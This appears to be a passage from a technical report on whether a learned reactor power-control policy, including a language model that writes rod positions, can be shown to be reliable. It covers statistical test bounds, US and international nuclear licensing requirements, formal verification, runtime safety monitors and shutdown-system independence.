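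Other evidence could justify a more favourable starting point, but Littlewood and Strigini find that it usually adds little. If a development method has produced ten successful products out of ten, the same kind of calculation gives its next product a 92% chance of success. Even that figure assumes the new product resembles the old ones. Learned power controllers have no comparable service record.

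They also warn against assuming that software that works for two inputs will work for everything in between. A language model that writes rod positions as text can succeed at requests for 79% and 81% power and still fail at 80%, because a single wrong digit can move a bank by ten steps or more.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach a similar conclusion by calculating test times. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission would have to run for over a million years, on average, to fail once. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

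However, Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that act rarely and run quickly in tests, which includes a single-shot reactor policy. At two power changes a day, a team would need about 22,000 runs without a severe excursion to show with 95% confidence that one happens at most once in ten years. If each simulation lasted ten seconds, one computer would finish in two and a half days. Butler and Finelli's main objection therefore hardly applies to a claim of this size, and the simulator's accuracy is the stronger reason for doubt.

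### Conservative Bayesian replies

Bayesian methods start from an assessor's beliefs about p and update them with test results. Critics can always dispute the starting beliefs. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, reduce this problem by asking assessors to state only what they can defend. Their method then gives the most pessimistic result from all the sets of starting beliefs that fit those statements.

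Suppose an assessor can justify 90% confidence that severe excursions occur in at most one power change in 10,000, and assumes nothing else. Before any testing, the worst case is a 10% chance that the policy always fails. The chance of a year of 730 power changes without a severe excursion is then 0.9 × 0.9999⁷³⁰, or 84%. After 2,000 simulated runs without a severe excursion, a policy that always fails is ruled out. The worst case is now a failure probability of about 0.054%, because a policy that fails this often would still pass the test a third of the time and could cause a severe excursion later. Salako and Muhammad's formula then gives at least a 92% chance of a year without one.

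More testing barely improves that figure, which cannot rise above 93% because the assessor never claimed that the policy was better than one in 10,000. Most of the result comes from the initial 90%, which is hard to justify for a learned policy. Strigini and Povyakalo show how to include evidence that software may be free of faults. That could help with a short program that engineers can analyse line by line, but the Illinois model has known misses and no comparable argument to support it.

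Salako and Zhao (2022) extend the approach to cases where assessors doubt that test runs are independent, using a nuclear protection system as their example. Salako and Muhammad say that small departures from independence can change the result significantly. This is a particular concern for feedback policies, where one mistake can lead to the next.

### Making rare failures happen more often

Direct simulation uses most of its runs on cases that the policy handles easily. Importance sampling draws difficult cases more often and then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose rod strength is normally distributed across runs, with a standard deviation of 5% of its expected value. The policy receives a request for two-thirds power and issues a command that would be exactly right for rods of expected strength. In the simple model used earlier, power ends more than 10% too high if the rods are over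 20% weaker than expected. The probability of this is about 0.0032%, because 20% is four standard deviations.

Direct simulation would produce one such failure in about 32,000 runs, and estimating the probability to within about 10% would take about 3.2 million runs. Importance sampling could draw rod strengths centred on 80% of the expected value, so that half of the runs fail. Each failure is then weighted by the probability density of its rod strength under the original distribution, divided by its density under the new one. A failure with rods exactly 20% weak counts as 1/2,981 of a failure. With this method, about 450 runs would give the same precision.

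The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. In this example, rods 20% stronger than expected would leave power 10% too low, an equally likely and also severe excursion. A sampler centred on weak rods would almost never draw strong ones, so its estimate would be half the true probability. Its runs would still agree closely, so the spread between them would not reveal the error.

Splitting suits failures that develop in stages. Suppose one feedback run in 20 reaches a 4% power error. The simulator saves the state of those runs and restarts copies with new random noise. If one copy in 20 reaches 7%, and one in 20 of the copies restarted from there reaches 10%, the probability of a run reaching 10% is 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20, or one in 8,000. With 1,000 runs at each stage, about 50 would reach the next level, enough to estimate that probability within roughly 25%. Direct simulation would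 need about 140,000 runs for the same precision. But splitting requires some randomness after each restart. It also requires access to the reactor's state during the run, which KOMODO does not provide. It would better suit the noisy microreactor tests that Tunkle and colleagues ran.

Adaptive stress testing trains a second program to make the policy fail. That program chooses disturbances, such as sensor errors, and earns a higher reward for causing a failure with likely disturbances than with unlikely ones. For example, a policy might fail either after one sensor error of six standard deviations or after ten consecutive errors of one standard deviation in the same direction. If the noise is normally distributed, the ten small errors are about 440,000 times as likely as one large error and nine perfect readings. A search for only the largest single error would miss the more likely failure.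 Aerospace researchers developed the method to test aircraft collision-avoidance software, and others have since used it on simulated self-driving cars.

For the Illinois policy, a search could vary the requested power and the strength of each rod bank to find the smallest departure from normal that causes a severe excursion. The two-bank commands would be the natural place to start. Any failure it found would be useful to the designers, but a search that found none would not give a bound like 3/n, because there might be failures in cases it did not try.

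## What do nuclear safety rules ask for that a success rate does not supply?

Nuclear safety rules require evidence of how engineers built a system, how it can fail, and what protects the plant when it does. A success rate provides little of this evidence. In the United States, plant designers must assume that the power controller will malfunction and show that the protection system still keeps the fuel within its limits. A learned policy with a mediocre score could therefore be acceptable while one with a perfect score is not, depending on the worst commands each could send to the rods.

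### Why the controller ranks below the protection system

Regulators set stricter requirements for equipment whose failure would do more harm. The top category used by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, is known as safety-related. The NRC's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* reserves it for equipment that keeps the reactor's pressurised cooling circuit intact, shuts the reactor down and keeps it shut down, or prevents or limits accidents that could expose people outside the site to radiation. The protection system qualifies because it shuts the reactor down, but a power controller normally doesn't, because the protection system can shut the reactor down without it.

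The controller is still subject to safety rules. Under NRC guidance, safety-related systems belong to a wider group called "important to safety", and the main US design criteria cover the whole group. The licensing regulation defines a reactor's "controls" as equipment whose manipulation directly affects reactivity or power. A program that orders rod movements therefore operates the controls, a task US rules have long reserved for licensed operators. Existing automatic rod control works under an operator's supervision, and a learned policy would presumably have to do the same.

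Other countries use similar rankings. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear I&C and Electrical System Standards List* (2020) distinguishes safety systems, other systems important to safety, and systems with no safety role. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard IEC 61226 sorts functions more finely, with those that have the principal role in safety, such as emergency shutdown, in category A and lesser ones in B and C. Power control usually falls into B or C, depending on how much the plant's safety analysis relies on it. IEC 61513 covers complete systems, IEC 60880 covers software for category A, and IEC 62138 covers software for B and C. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide SSG-39 covers the design of the same equipment.

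A controller's rank can rise if designers rely on it more. If they argue that a learned policy is so steady that the plant needs fewer automatic shutdown functions, the policy would be helping to prevent accidents, and regulators would expect much stronger evidence for it. Part 53, a newer US framework for reactors of any type, has a middle rank for equipment that is safety-significant but not safety-related. For the design features that a plant relies on in the events its licence covers, the NRC's *Design requirements* accepts analysis, tests, prototypes, operating experience or a combination. Simulation counts as analysis, but the evidence must cover the whole range of conditions in which the feature has to work during the plant's life, and the main Illinois test covered one starting state.

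### What the US design criteria require

The NRC's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, which date from 1971 and were last amended in 2007, set minimum requirements for water-cooled plants and serve as guidance for other types. The NRC's separate *Guidance for Developing Principal Design Criteria for Non-Light-Water Reactors* covers designs such as the gas-cooled microreactor that Tunkle and colleagues simulated.

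Few of the criteria deal directly with normal control. Criterion 13 requires instruments that work in normal operation, expected disturbances and accidents, and controls that keep the plant's variables within set ranges. Power is only one of those variables, and an end-point test checks it only once. Criterion 12 requires a design in which harmful power oscillations are impossible or the plant can reliably detect and suppress them. It would cover the slow xenon swings and the oscillations caused by delayed readings described earlier.

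Criterion 10 requires the core, the control system and the protection system to keep the fuel within its limits even during events expected at least once in a plant's life. These events include a turbine trip and the loss of all outside power. Neither the Illinois study nor Park's tested a turbine trip.

Criterion 26 requires two independent ways of controlling reactivity that work on different principles. One must use rods and have enough margin to cope with a stuck rod. The other must handle planned power changes, including the effects of xenon. In a pressurised-water reactor, this second method usually uses boron in the cooling water. Beja-Battais and colleagues let a learned policy control the boron while a conventional controller moved the rods, which keeps the two methods separate. A single policy that controlled both would connect systems that the criterion requires to be independent.

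Several criteria apply only to the protection system, so a power controller can be acceptable without meeting any of them. The protection system must act automatically, keep working after any single failure, allow testing while the reactor runs, and go to a safe state if it loses power. Designers must also use different kinds of equipment or different measurements where practical, so that one flaw does not disable the whole system.

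Under Criterion 24, if a component of the control system fails, or one that the control and protection systems share, the remaining protection equipment must still meet all the protection system's requirements. Suppose a plant has four power gauges for protection, and the controller also reads one of them. If that gauge sticks at a low reading, a feedback policy will raise the power to correct an error that does not exist. The fault also leaves the protection system with only three working gauges, which must be able to shut the reactor down even if one of them fails too.

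Learned policies often use many more inputs than a PID controller. If some of these inputs came from protection instruments, the plant's designers would have to analyse each connection.

The separation requirement is weaker for research reactors. NRC guidance says most non-power reactors can pose acceptably small risks without separating protection from other systems. The team at PUR-1 still left the safety systems in full control. A research reactor is a sensible place to try a learned policy, but approval there would not show that the arrangement meets the separation rules for a power plant.

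### When the controller causes the fault

Criterion 25 of the US rules requires the protection system to keep the fuel within its limits after any single malfunction of the reactivity controls, such as an accidental withdrawal of control rods. The analysis assumes that the malfunction happens, so how often the controller causes it does not affect the result. This is why US rules do not require a success rate. For example, NRC reviewers examine an uncontrolled withdrawal of a rod bank that begins at very low power, and check that the fuel stays far enough from the conditions in which a film of steam would cover it.

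A simple controller can malfunction in only a few ways. If it moves one rod bank at a fixed speed, the worst it can do is drive the bank all the way in or out. The Illinois policy chooses when each of two banks starts moving, how fast it travels and where it stops. Safety analysts would look for the worst command that the rod equipment would accept, even if the policy issued no command of that kind in 2,000 runs.

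In the main test, bank 2 began at step 100 and could withdraw to step 180. If each step added 5 pcm, an invented value, full withdrawal would add 400 pcm. At two steps per second, the speed Lee and colleagues set for their proportional baseline, the withdrawal would take 40 seconds, and the fuel would have time to warm and offset some of the added reactivity. At 20 steps per second, it would take four seconds. Criterion 28 therefore requires limits on both the amount and the rate of a reactivity increase. Lee and colleagues say that commands must respect limits on rod speed, but their definition of an admissible command requires only that the speed be above zero. In a plant, a motor with a fixed top speed would limit rod speed whatever the policy's command.

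Commands that move the banks in opposite directions need their own analysis because they can concentrate heat in one part of the core. A single wrong output from the policy could cause both movements, and an existing safety analysis that assumes one bank moves at a time would not cover this.

The criteria also count several failures caused by one event as a single failure. The eight copies of a policy that Tunkle and colleagues used to turn eight drums are therefore not independent controllers, because a flaw in the policy could send all eight drums the wrong way together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The criteria still list such failures among the areas where their requirements are incomplete.

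### What must accompany test results

Standards for nuclear software focus on how people develop and check it. The best-known US standard for safety systems is the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' IEEE 603. US regulations incorporate its 1991 edition and two versions of an earlier standard. According to guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which version a plant must follow depends partly on when it was licensed. In December 2025, the NRC proposed adding the 2018 edition (NRC, 2025), which includes guidance on common-cause failures, although an NRC advisory committee heard that the proposal would omit the first sentence of that guidance. The change would matter little for an ordinary power controller, because IEEE 603 covers safety systems.

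The IEC standards apply similar practices to systems of every rank, with less rigour for the lower ones. One of these practices is traceability, in which engineers record each requirement and link it to the part of the design that meets it and the test that checks it. In a hand-written controller, a reviewer can find the line that limits rod speed. The Illinois model has 360 million adjustable numbers, and no identifiable group of them represents a speed limit. Its developers could trace a requirement to training data and test results, but that would show only that the policy usually meets it. Each requirement also needs a source. Lee and colleagues chose the ±5% tolerance because they regard it as common practice, not because it corresponds to a limit in a particular plant.

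Controlled development means that a team can identify the exact version of every tool and file used to produce the finished system. For a learned policy this includes the training data, since a mistake there can become a mistake in the policy. The Illinois team made a good start by using fixed simulator settings and reproducible random seeds, and by publishing its code. A nuclear quality programme would add approved procedures, formal records and a process for correcting errors.

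Protection software must also behave deterministically, so that the same inputs always give the same output within a known time. The Illinois model's random sampling breaks this rule, and engineers who switched it off would have to repeat the tests. Lee and colleagues report that the model takes milliseconds to produce a command, but they do not give a maximum time. A power controller can tolerate a little more variation than a shutdown system, but a feedback policy still needs a guaranteed response time because late commands can cause oscillation.

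Independent verification requires people outside the development team to check the work. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation includes this in its safety assessment principles, which divide the safety argument for important software into two parts. Developers show that they used a sound process, and other specialists then gain confidence by separate means, such as analysing the finished program or running statistical tests. The 5,000 simulated demands at Sizewell B belong to the second part. A learned policy with a perfect test record but a poorly documented development process would still lack the first part.

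In a fault analysis, engineers work out what happens when each input or component fails. Lee and colleagues sorted their misses by type of command, which helps find weak points, but they tested none of the equipment faults discussed earlier, such as stuck rods and biased gauges.

Defence against common-cause failure is mainly a requirement for the protection system, but it also affects how engineers may use a learned controller, because the same error should not cause both systems to fail. If engineers used one simulator both to train the policy and to set the power level at which the reactor shuts down, an error in the simulated rod worth could cause the policy to overshoot and the shutdown level to be set incorrectly. Giving the two systems separate computers and cables would not prevent this.

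A learned policy also makes change control harder. US plants may alter their equipment without prior approval only if the change passes a set of screening questions. One question is whether the change could cause a malfunction with a different result from any in the plant's safety analysis. Replacing a controller that moves one bank with a policy that moves two in opposite directions could fail that test. Retraining would be a further change, and it can replace the behaviour that an earlier safety review examined, as the Illinois model's shift away from two-bank commands showed.

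### Where numerical reliability targets exist

The industrial standard IEC 61508 sets four levels of reliability for safety systems. At the strictest level, a system that acts on demand must have a failure probability between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000. A system that acts continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours.

For ordinary control systems, by contrast, the standard does not let designers claim less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about one in 11 years, unless they develop the controller as a safety system. Even an excellent test result is not enough by itself to justify a lower rate. The Illinois result does not reach the threshold in any case. The upper bound calculated earlier, about one severe excursion a year, is roughly 12 times the threshold, although many such excursions would not be dangerous.

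Nuclear regulators are also wary of claims of very high reliability. British practice has long been to claim a failure probability no lower than about one in 10,000 per demand for a single computer-based protection system. Designers who need a lower figure add a second system that works differently.

US rules for instrumentation are mostly qualitative. Criterion 29 requires "an extremely high probability" that the protection and reactivity control systems will perform their safety functions during expected disturbances, but does not define the phrase. Reviewers instead check for prescribed features, such as separation and the ability to survive a single failure. The NRC's *Acceptance Criteria and Guidelines for Instrumentation and Control Systems Important to Safety* groups the review criteria into regulations, the General Design Criteria, regulatory guides and NRC staff positions.

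Requiring prescribed features makes sense for software, because a reviewer can more easily confirm that two systems are separate than that a program fails only once in a million demands. However, compliance does not measure how safe the plant is, and rules written for familiar equipment may not fit a new design. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh made the second point in July 2026, saying that the agency did not want to "force fit new technologies into licensing frameworks" that no longer suit them. Prescribed features are still the better test for learned controllers, because nobody has enough operating experience to support a failure probability.

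### What changed in the US rules in 2026

In October 2026, the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants for commercial reactor licences reuse analyses, test data and other information from demonstration programmes run by the Departments of Energy and Defense. ExecutiveGov reports that applicants must identify how the proposed plant differs from the demonstration reactor, including in any design, site or hazard that could affect safety. They must still show that the commercial plant meets all NRC requirements. The rule takes effect 30 days after publication.

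According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, supporters described the traditional licensing routes as slow and expensive. Supporters included the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and the reactor developers Valar Atomics and Deep Fission. Sceptics included the Union of Concerned Scientists and energy agencies in Oregon and New York. Opponents argued that the rule could bypass independent civilian oversight because some of the data might be classified, and that demonstration reactors may have different risk thresholds and containment arrangements from commercial plants. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently, and added a passage to the rule confirming that safety standards had not changed.

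The written safeguards resolve most of these objections, but they depend on the NRC having enough skilled reviewers. An applicant's list of differences, for example, is useful only if a reviewer can spot what is missing from it. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that the agency had lost "the very senior, most experienced folks". The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts.

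The duty to identify differences would matter especially for a learned controller. Suppose MARVEL, Idaho National Laboratory's planned microreactor, ran successfully under a learned policy for a year, and a company wanted to use the results for a commercial plant. If the new plant had different fuel or control drums, the company would have to retrain the policy, and the year of results would have come from a different policy. The records could still support claims about the training method, the instruments and the response to faults.

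The results would carry over better if a company built identical reactors and left the policy unchanged. That could happen with the Army's Janus programme, which in August 2026 awarded up to $2.2 billion to five vendors for microreactors at military bases. But identical reactors can face different demand. Results from a base with steady consumption would be a poor guide to how the policy would handle large, sudden changes at a remote mine. Beja-Battais and colleagues' policies failed most of their runs when the kind of demand changed, so the list of differences should include the pattern of demand.

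In July 2026, the NRC proposed a larger overhaul. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes 17 sets of changes, which Nieh hoped to send to the commission for a final decision around the end of the year. The proposal would allow more use of risk calculations in place of prescribed rules and relax the approval process for some design changes. If it is adopted, a controller's failure probability could matter more in US licensing than it does now.

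The proposal would also focus safety analysis on "credible, realistic risks". Engineers usually judge whether an event is credible from its physical causes and from operating experience. A learned policy has almost no operating experience, and it can issue combinations of commands that no engineer would have designed. A company might argue that a command is not credible because it never appeared in 100,000 simulated runs. The runs would then help decide which accidents the plant must be able to withstand. That use is much more consequential than measuring the controller's accuracy, so it would need correspondingly better evidence that the simulator and the scenarios are right.

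### What regulators say about AI

The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States published a joint paper on AI in September 2024. They recommend judging each use by how serious a failure would be and how much the system can do without a person. This advice fits the ranking of functions described above but adds autonomy as a separate concern. A program that carries out rod movements needs different evidence from one that only suggests them, even if both contain the same model.

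The NRC set out four levels of autonomy in its 2023 strategic plan for AI. AI informs human decisions at the first level, works with people on decisions at the second, decides under human supervision at the third, and acts without human intervention at the fourth. Lee and colleagues suggest a near-term role at about the second level, in which the policy proposes commands and a person or another program checks them in a detailed simulation before approving them. Their test had no such check. The simulator carried out every command unmodified, so the 97.4% success rate measures the policy alone. Experiments with operators would be needed to show whether they would catch the bad commands or begin to approve everything after a long run of good ones.

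The NRC also commissioned Southwest Research Institute, a non-profit, to look for gaps in its guidance on AI. One problem the institute identified in 2024 was that some guides assume a person will carry out certain actions. Such a guide may specify the operator's training but not what should replace that training when a program does the work.

In September 2026, NRC officials said a revised AI strategy would follow within months. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reports that most of the plans concern the agency's own work, such as helping inspectors spend less time on administration. Caroline Carusone, the NRC's chief AI officer, said of AI used by reactor operators that the agency needs to understand "what it does, what evidence it supports and how it could fail". She said the agency was still evaluating where its regulatory approaches may have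 to change.

The Illinois study answers part of the first question for normal operation, but little of the last one. Syed Bahauddin Alam, who supervised the study, acknowledges NRC grants, but research funding does not imply that the agency approves of the control policy.

### How the Illinois evidence compares

Lee and colleagues claim performance on the tested task and reliability within the range of simulated cases, but say that their results do not establish safety for use in a plant. The table compares their evidence with the main requirements. "Graded" means that a requirement applies less rigorously to a controller than to a protection system.

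| Requirement | Does it apply to a power controller? | Evidence from the Illinois study |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable tests with a stated pass mark | Yes | **Supplied:** 2,000 separate runs, with public test programs |
| Control within set ranges (Criterion 13) | Yes | **Partly supplied:** final power only, from fixed starting positions |
| Fuel within limits during expected disturbances (Criterion 10) | Yes, together with protection | **Absent** |
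| Limits on the amount and rate of reactivity increases (Criterion 28) | Yes | **Partly supplied:** limits on rod position, but no stated maximum speed |
| Protection against the controller's worst malfunction (Criterion 25) | It applies to protection, but designers must know what the controller can do | **Absent** |
| Separation from protection (Criterion 24) | Yes | **Absent:** the study recommends several layers of defence but does not design them |
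| Simulator validated for this use | Yes, if the case relies on simulation | **Partly supplied:** comparisons with other programs |
| Traceable requirements | Graded | **Partly supplied:** a stated tolerance, with no link to a plant limit |
| Controlled development | Graded | **Partly supplied:** public code and reproducible seeds, but no nuclear quality programme |
| Deterministic behaviour | Strictest for protection | **Absent:** random choice of output and no longest response time |
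| Independent verification | Graded | **Absent:** the public code would make it possible |
| Fault analysis | Graded | **Partly supplied:** misses sorted by type of command, but no equipment faults |
| Defence against common-cause failure | Mainly protection | **Absent** |
| Change control | Yes | **Absent:** results for retrained versions, but no rule for accepting one |
| Numerical reliability target | Mainly protection, and not in every country | **Absent:** no target and no estimate for plant conditions |

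## Can verification, monitoring or a separate shutdown system make up the difference?

A separate shutdown system makes up much of the difference, because it can stop most accidents regardless of what the learned policy did. A simple monitor between the policy and the control rods can also block dangerous commands before the rods move. Mathematical proof can cover conditions that nobody tested, but so far only for networks far smaller than the Illinois language model. All three depend on a model of the plant, which engineers still have to validate.

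### Calculating every state the reactor could reach

Reachability analysis covers a whole range of starting states at once, whereas a simulation follows the reactor from only one. At each time step, it calculates a set guaranteed to contain every state the modelled reactor could be in. If none of these sets includes an unsafe state, the controller keeps the modelled reactor safe over those time steps, whichever state in the range it starts from.

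Suppose the only variable is the error x, the number of percentage points by which power exceeds the request. At each step a small neural network outputs a correction u(x), and the new error is x − u(x). Power starts 4 to 6 points too high and must stay within 7 points of the request. The network has learned to correct half the error each time, but the analysis has to establish this from the network's internal numbers, using bounds instead of exact values.

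A crude method bounds the error x and the correction u separately. If x is between 4 and 6, u is between 2 and 3, so the new error is at least 4 − 3 = 1 and at most 6 − 2 = 4. Neither extreme can happen, because the larger correction always goes with the larger error. A better method bounds u(x) between two straight lines, here 0.4x and 0.6x, which keeps the link between error and correction.

| Step | True range of error | Crude bounds | Straight-line bounds |
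|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 6 | 4 to 6 | 4 to 6 |
| 1 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 4 | 1.6 to 3.6 |
| 2 | 1 to 1.5 | −1 to 3.5 | 0.64 to 2.16 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.75 | −2.75 to 4 | 0.26 to 1.30 |
| 4 | 0.25 to 0.38 | −4.75 to 5.38 | 0.10 to 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.13 to 0.19 | −7.44 to 7.75 | 0.04 to 0.47 |

By step 5 the crude bounds extend beyond 7 points, although the true error is almost zero. The method has then neither proved the controller safe nor found a failure. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early methods for analysing neural controllers often produced large overestimates of this kind.

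The analysis can also cover uncertainty about the plant. If the rods may be up to 10% weaker or stronger than expected, the straight-line bounds put the new error between 0.34x and 0.64x. The error still shrinks at every step, so a single proof covers every rod strength in that range, while the 2,000 Illinois runs covered only one. But the proof applies only to reactors that obey the equation, which has no delay, so it does not cover delayed readings, for example.

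### How large a controller the tools can handle

In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) compared their own tool, CLIPPER, with five others on 12 problems from a 2025 competition, such as keeping a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The largest problems had 12 state variables and the longest ran for 50 time steps. In four of the problems, the controller does not meet the requirements. CLIPPER certified six of the other eight, taking between half a second and 14 minutes on each. None of the tools could certify the remaining two, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft.

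The microreactor model that Tunkle and colleagues used has about a dozen state variables for the neutrons, precursors, temperatures, iodine and xenon, which is close to the upper limit for verification. Park's simulated plant has 24. Each added variable multiplies the number of cases to check, a problem that *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls the curse of dimensionality. Dividing the range of one variable into ten pieces gives ten cases, but doing the same for 12 variables gives a trillion. The microreactor model's time horizon is a bigger obstacle than its number of variables. Even the 200-second training profile has 200 control steps, and the long test has 20,000.

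The training method can make a network faster to verify. On a robot-navigation problem, CLIPPER took 865 seconds to certify an ordinary network and 106 seconds to certify one of the same size that had been trained to resist small disturbances to its inputs. A team that wants to prove properties of a reactor controller should therefore plan for verification before training it.

The Illinois language model is well out of range of these verification tools. Going by the published layer sizes, the largest network that any tool certified has about 20,800 parameters. The Illinois model has 360 million, about 17,000 times as many. Akinwande and colleagues note that verifiers can handle larger networks if they analyse the network without the plant, but this would bound only the rod command, not the resulting power.

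The way the model produces commands also makes a worst-case proof difficult. A tiny change in its internal calculations can alter a digit in a rod position. Random sampling gives almost any valid command some chance of appearing, and the proof would have to allow for all of these commands, so engineers would first need to switch off the sampling.

With that change, the main Illinois version could be tested on every possible input, because only the requested power varies. If requests ran from 0.5 to 1.5 times the starting power and had three decimal places, there would be 1,001 of them. Running them all in KOMODO would take half as many runs as the original test and show exactly which ones fail in the simulated reactor. Testing every case soon becomes impractical as inputs are added. Allowing each bank to start at any of 181 positions would raise the number of cases to about 33 million.

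### A monitor that blocks a rod command

Engineers can also check each command at runtime without first proving the policy safe. The best-known arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first proposed for testing new controllers on safety-critical machines. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that does not have to be trusted, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one is in control. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends runtime checks of this kind where complete verification is infeasible.

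In an invented example, a reactor is at 80% power with bank 2 at step 100, and the operator requests 90%. Each step of withdrawal adds 5 pcm, which raises the settled power by one percentage point. The correct command is step 110, but the policy gets a digit wrong and writes 130. The monitor's upper limit is 103% power.

1. The monitor reads the bank's position and calculates that 30 steps of withdrawal would add 150 pcm.
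2. It allows for rods 10% stronger and temperature feedback 10% weaker than expected. The reactivity could then be 165 pcm, with only 4.5 pcm offset per percentage point, so power could reach about 117%.
3. Since 117% is above the limit, the monitor rejects the command before the rods move.
4. The safe controller takes over and withdraws the bank slowly, using the measured power to stop at 90%.

A predictive safety filter would change the command instead of rejecting it. It looks for the command u closest to the policy's command u_p that keeps every predicted state within limits:

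minimise |u − u_p|, subject to x(t) ≤ L for all t up to the prediction horizon.

The filter usually also requires the prediction to end in a state from which a backup controller can keep the plant safe. Here it would allow bank 2 to move to step 118, where the worst-case power is 102%. The expected power is 98%, which is safe but 8 percentage points above the request, because a filter prevents dangerous commands without making the policy accurate.

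Holding the rods still after a rejected command may not be safe either. *The OAPS solution* (2026) explains that in pressurised-water reactors, the coolant temperature and the core's power distribution can move outside their operating limits if the turbine's demand changes and nobody takes corrective action. The fallback during load-following therefore has to be a working controller.

A monitor could also check what each command would do if one bank stuck. It would then reject the earlier command in which two opposing bank movements nearly cancel. The calculation takes a few lines of code, so a reviewer can read all of it. Lee and colleagues leave such filters to future work.

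Monitors can also restrict a policy unnecessarily. Under Simplex, the untrusted controller may act only where engineers have shown that the safe controller can recover, so a cautious estimate of that region blocks many harmless commands. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) write in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that safety filters must solve an optimisation problem while the plant is running and can cause chattering. They enlarged the permitted region for mobile robots by switching between several safe controllers. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults and when they used a controller trained to copy an expert.

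### Argonne's reference governor

A reference governor checks the operator's request before it reaches the controller. At each step k it receives the requested value r_k and passes on a value

v_k = v_{k−1} + κ (r_k − v_{k−1}), with κ between 0 and 1.

At κ = 1 the governor accepts the request in full, and at κ = 0 it keeps the previous value. It uses a fast model of the plant to predict what would happen if the new value were held constant, then picks the largest κ for which every predicted quantity stays within its limits.

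*Design of a Supervisory Control System for Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors* (Dave, Lee and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory, 2022) applied this to a simulated 320-megawatt reactor cooled by molten salt. Three conventional PID-type controllers adjusted the power and two pumps, but none controlled the temperatures in the second salt loop, which carries heat away from the reactor's own loop. When power fell from 100% to 60% at 5% per minute, the temperature of the salt in that second loop dropped by about 2.2 °C where it entered the heat exchanger and rose by about 6 °C where it left.

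The team then set a minimum inlet temperature of 428.23 °C and repeated the power reduction with the governor in place. After about 347 seconds, the governor stopped the reduction. The temperature had not yet reached the limit, but it lags behind power, so the governor acted on its model's prediction of where the temperature would settle. At 700 seconds the team lowered the limit by 0.25 °C. The governor immediately allowed a further reduction and later intervened again. With noisy sensors, it still enforced the limit but stopped the reduction earlier.

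This was one manoeuvre in simulation, and the governor supervised conventional controllers, not a learned policy. Dave and colleagues say the governor is not meant to replace the plant's protection system. Its limits were meant to reduce wear and corrosion. Operators can bypass the governor in Argonne's design and in a version for several actuators in *Numerical Demonstration of Multiple Actuator Constraint Enforcement Algorithm* (2022), so a safety case would have to cover operation without it.

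Even a slightly wrong prediction can make the governor fail. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025), a later study, used the governor with reinforcement learning on the same reactor design. The fast model underestimated how much a temperature would vary during a power change, so the governor approved a request that broke the limit in the full simulator. The gap between a simulator and a real reactor could be larger than the gap between these two models.

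The mathematical guarantee has the same weakness. *Less Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications* (2024) proves that a governor always enforces its limits if the plant follows the stated model, disturbances are bounded, and the plant starts in a state from which the limits can be met. Updating the model during operation can make it more accurate, but *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (2026) reports that this can leave the governor without a permitted choice, because even keeping the previous value may break a limit under the new model.

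### Multiplying by the protection system's failure probability

The protection system can compensate for a poor controller because both have to fail before an accident becomes likely. If events that require a shutdown happen λ times a year, and the protection system fails on a fraction q of them, the expected number of failed shutdowns a year is

f = λ × q.

If a reactor needs its shutdown system once a year and the system fails one time in 10,000, a shutdown would fail about once in 10,000 years. No plausible amount of testing could show that the learned policy alone is that reliable. This is the strongest argument for keeping a separate protection system, as the PUR-1 team did.

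The product is valid only if the cause of the demand does not also impair the protection system. Let c be the share of demands whose cause disables it completely. Then

f = λ × [c + (1 − c) × q].

If c is 1%, a shutdown fails about once in 99 years, a hundred times as often as the simple product gives. The true rate stays below twice the simple product only if c is below about one in 10,000.

This can happen through the sensors. Suppose technicians calibrate all the power gauges against the same mistaken calculation, so that every gauge reads low. A feedback policy will then raise the true power, as with the stuck gauge described earlier, but this time the protection system will receive the same low reading. The margins in the shutdown settings should absorb a small error. A large error would both cause the overpower and delay the shutdown.

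Shared software is another concern of this type. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating safety-critical engineering, reports that operating experience with digital equipment in nuclear plants points to faults common to identical copies of a program as the main one.

The independence assumption can also fail when the controller and the protection system share no parts, because q is an average over the kinds of demand that engineers expected. A learned policy might create other kinds, such as a power rise concentrated in one part of the core. If 5% of demands were of this kind and the protection system failed on one in 100 of them, its overall failure probability would be about 0.06%, six times the original figure.

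Finally, the shutdown settings are based on an assumed maximum speed for the accident. Suppose the system acts at 110% power, the rods take two seconds to have an effect, and the fuel is safe up to 118%. If power rises by 2 percentage points per second, it peaks at about 114%. At 6 points per second it reaches 122%, and the shutdown comes too late even though every component worked. The rod motor's fixed top speed guards against this if it is no higher than the speed used in the analysis.

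### Why frequent control errors still matter

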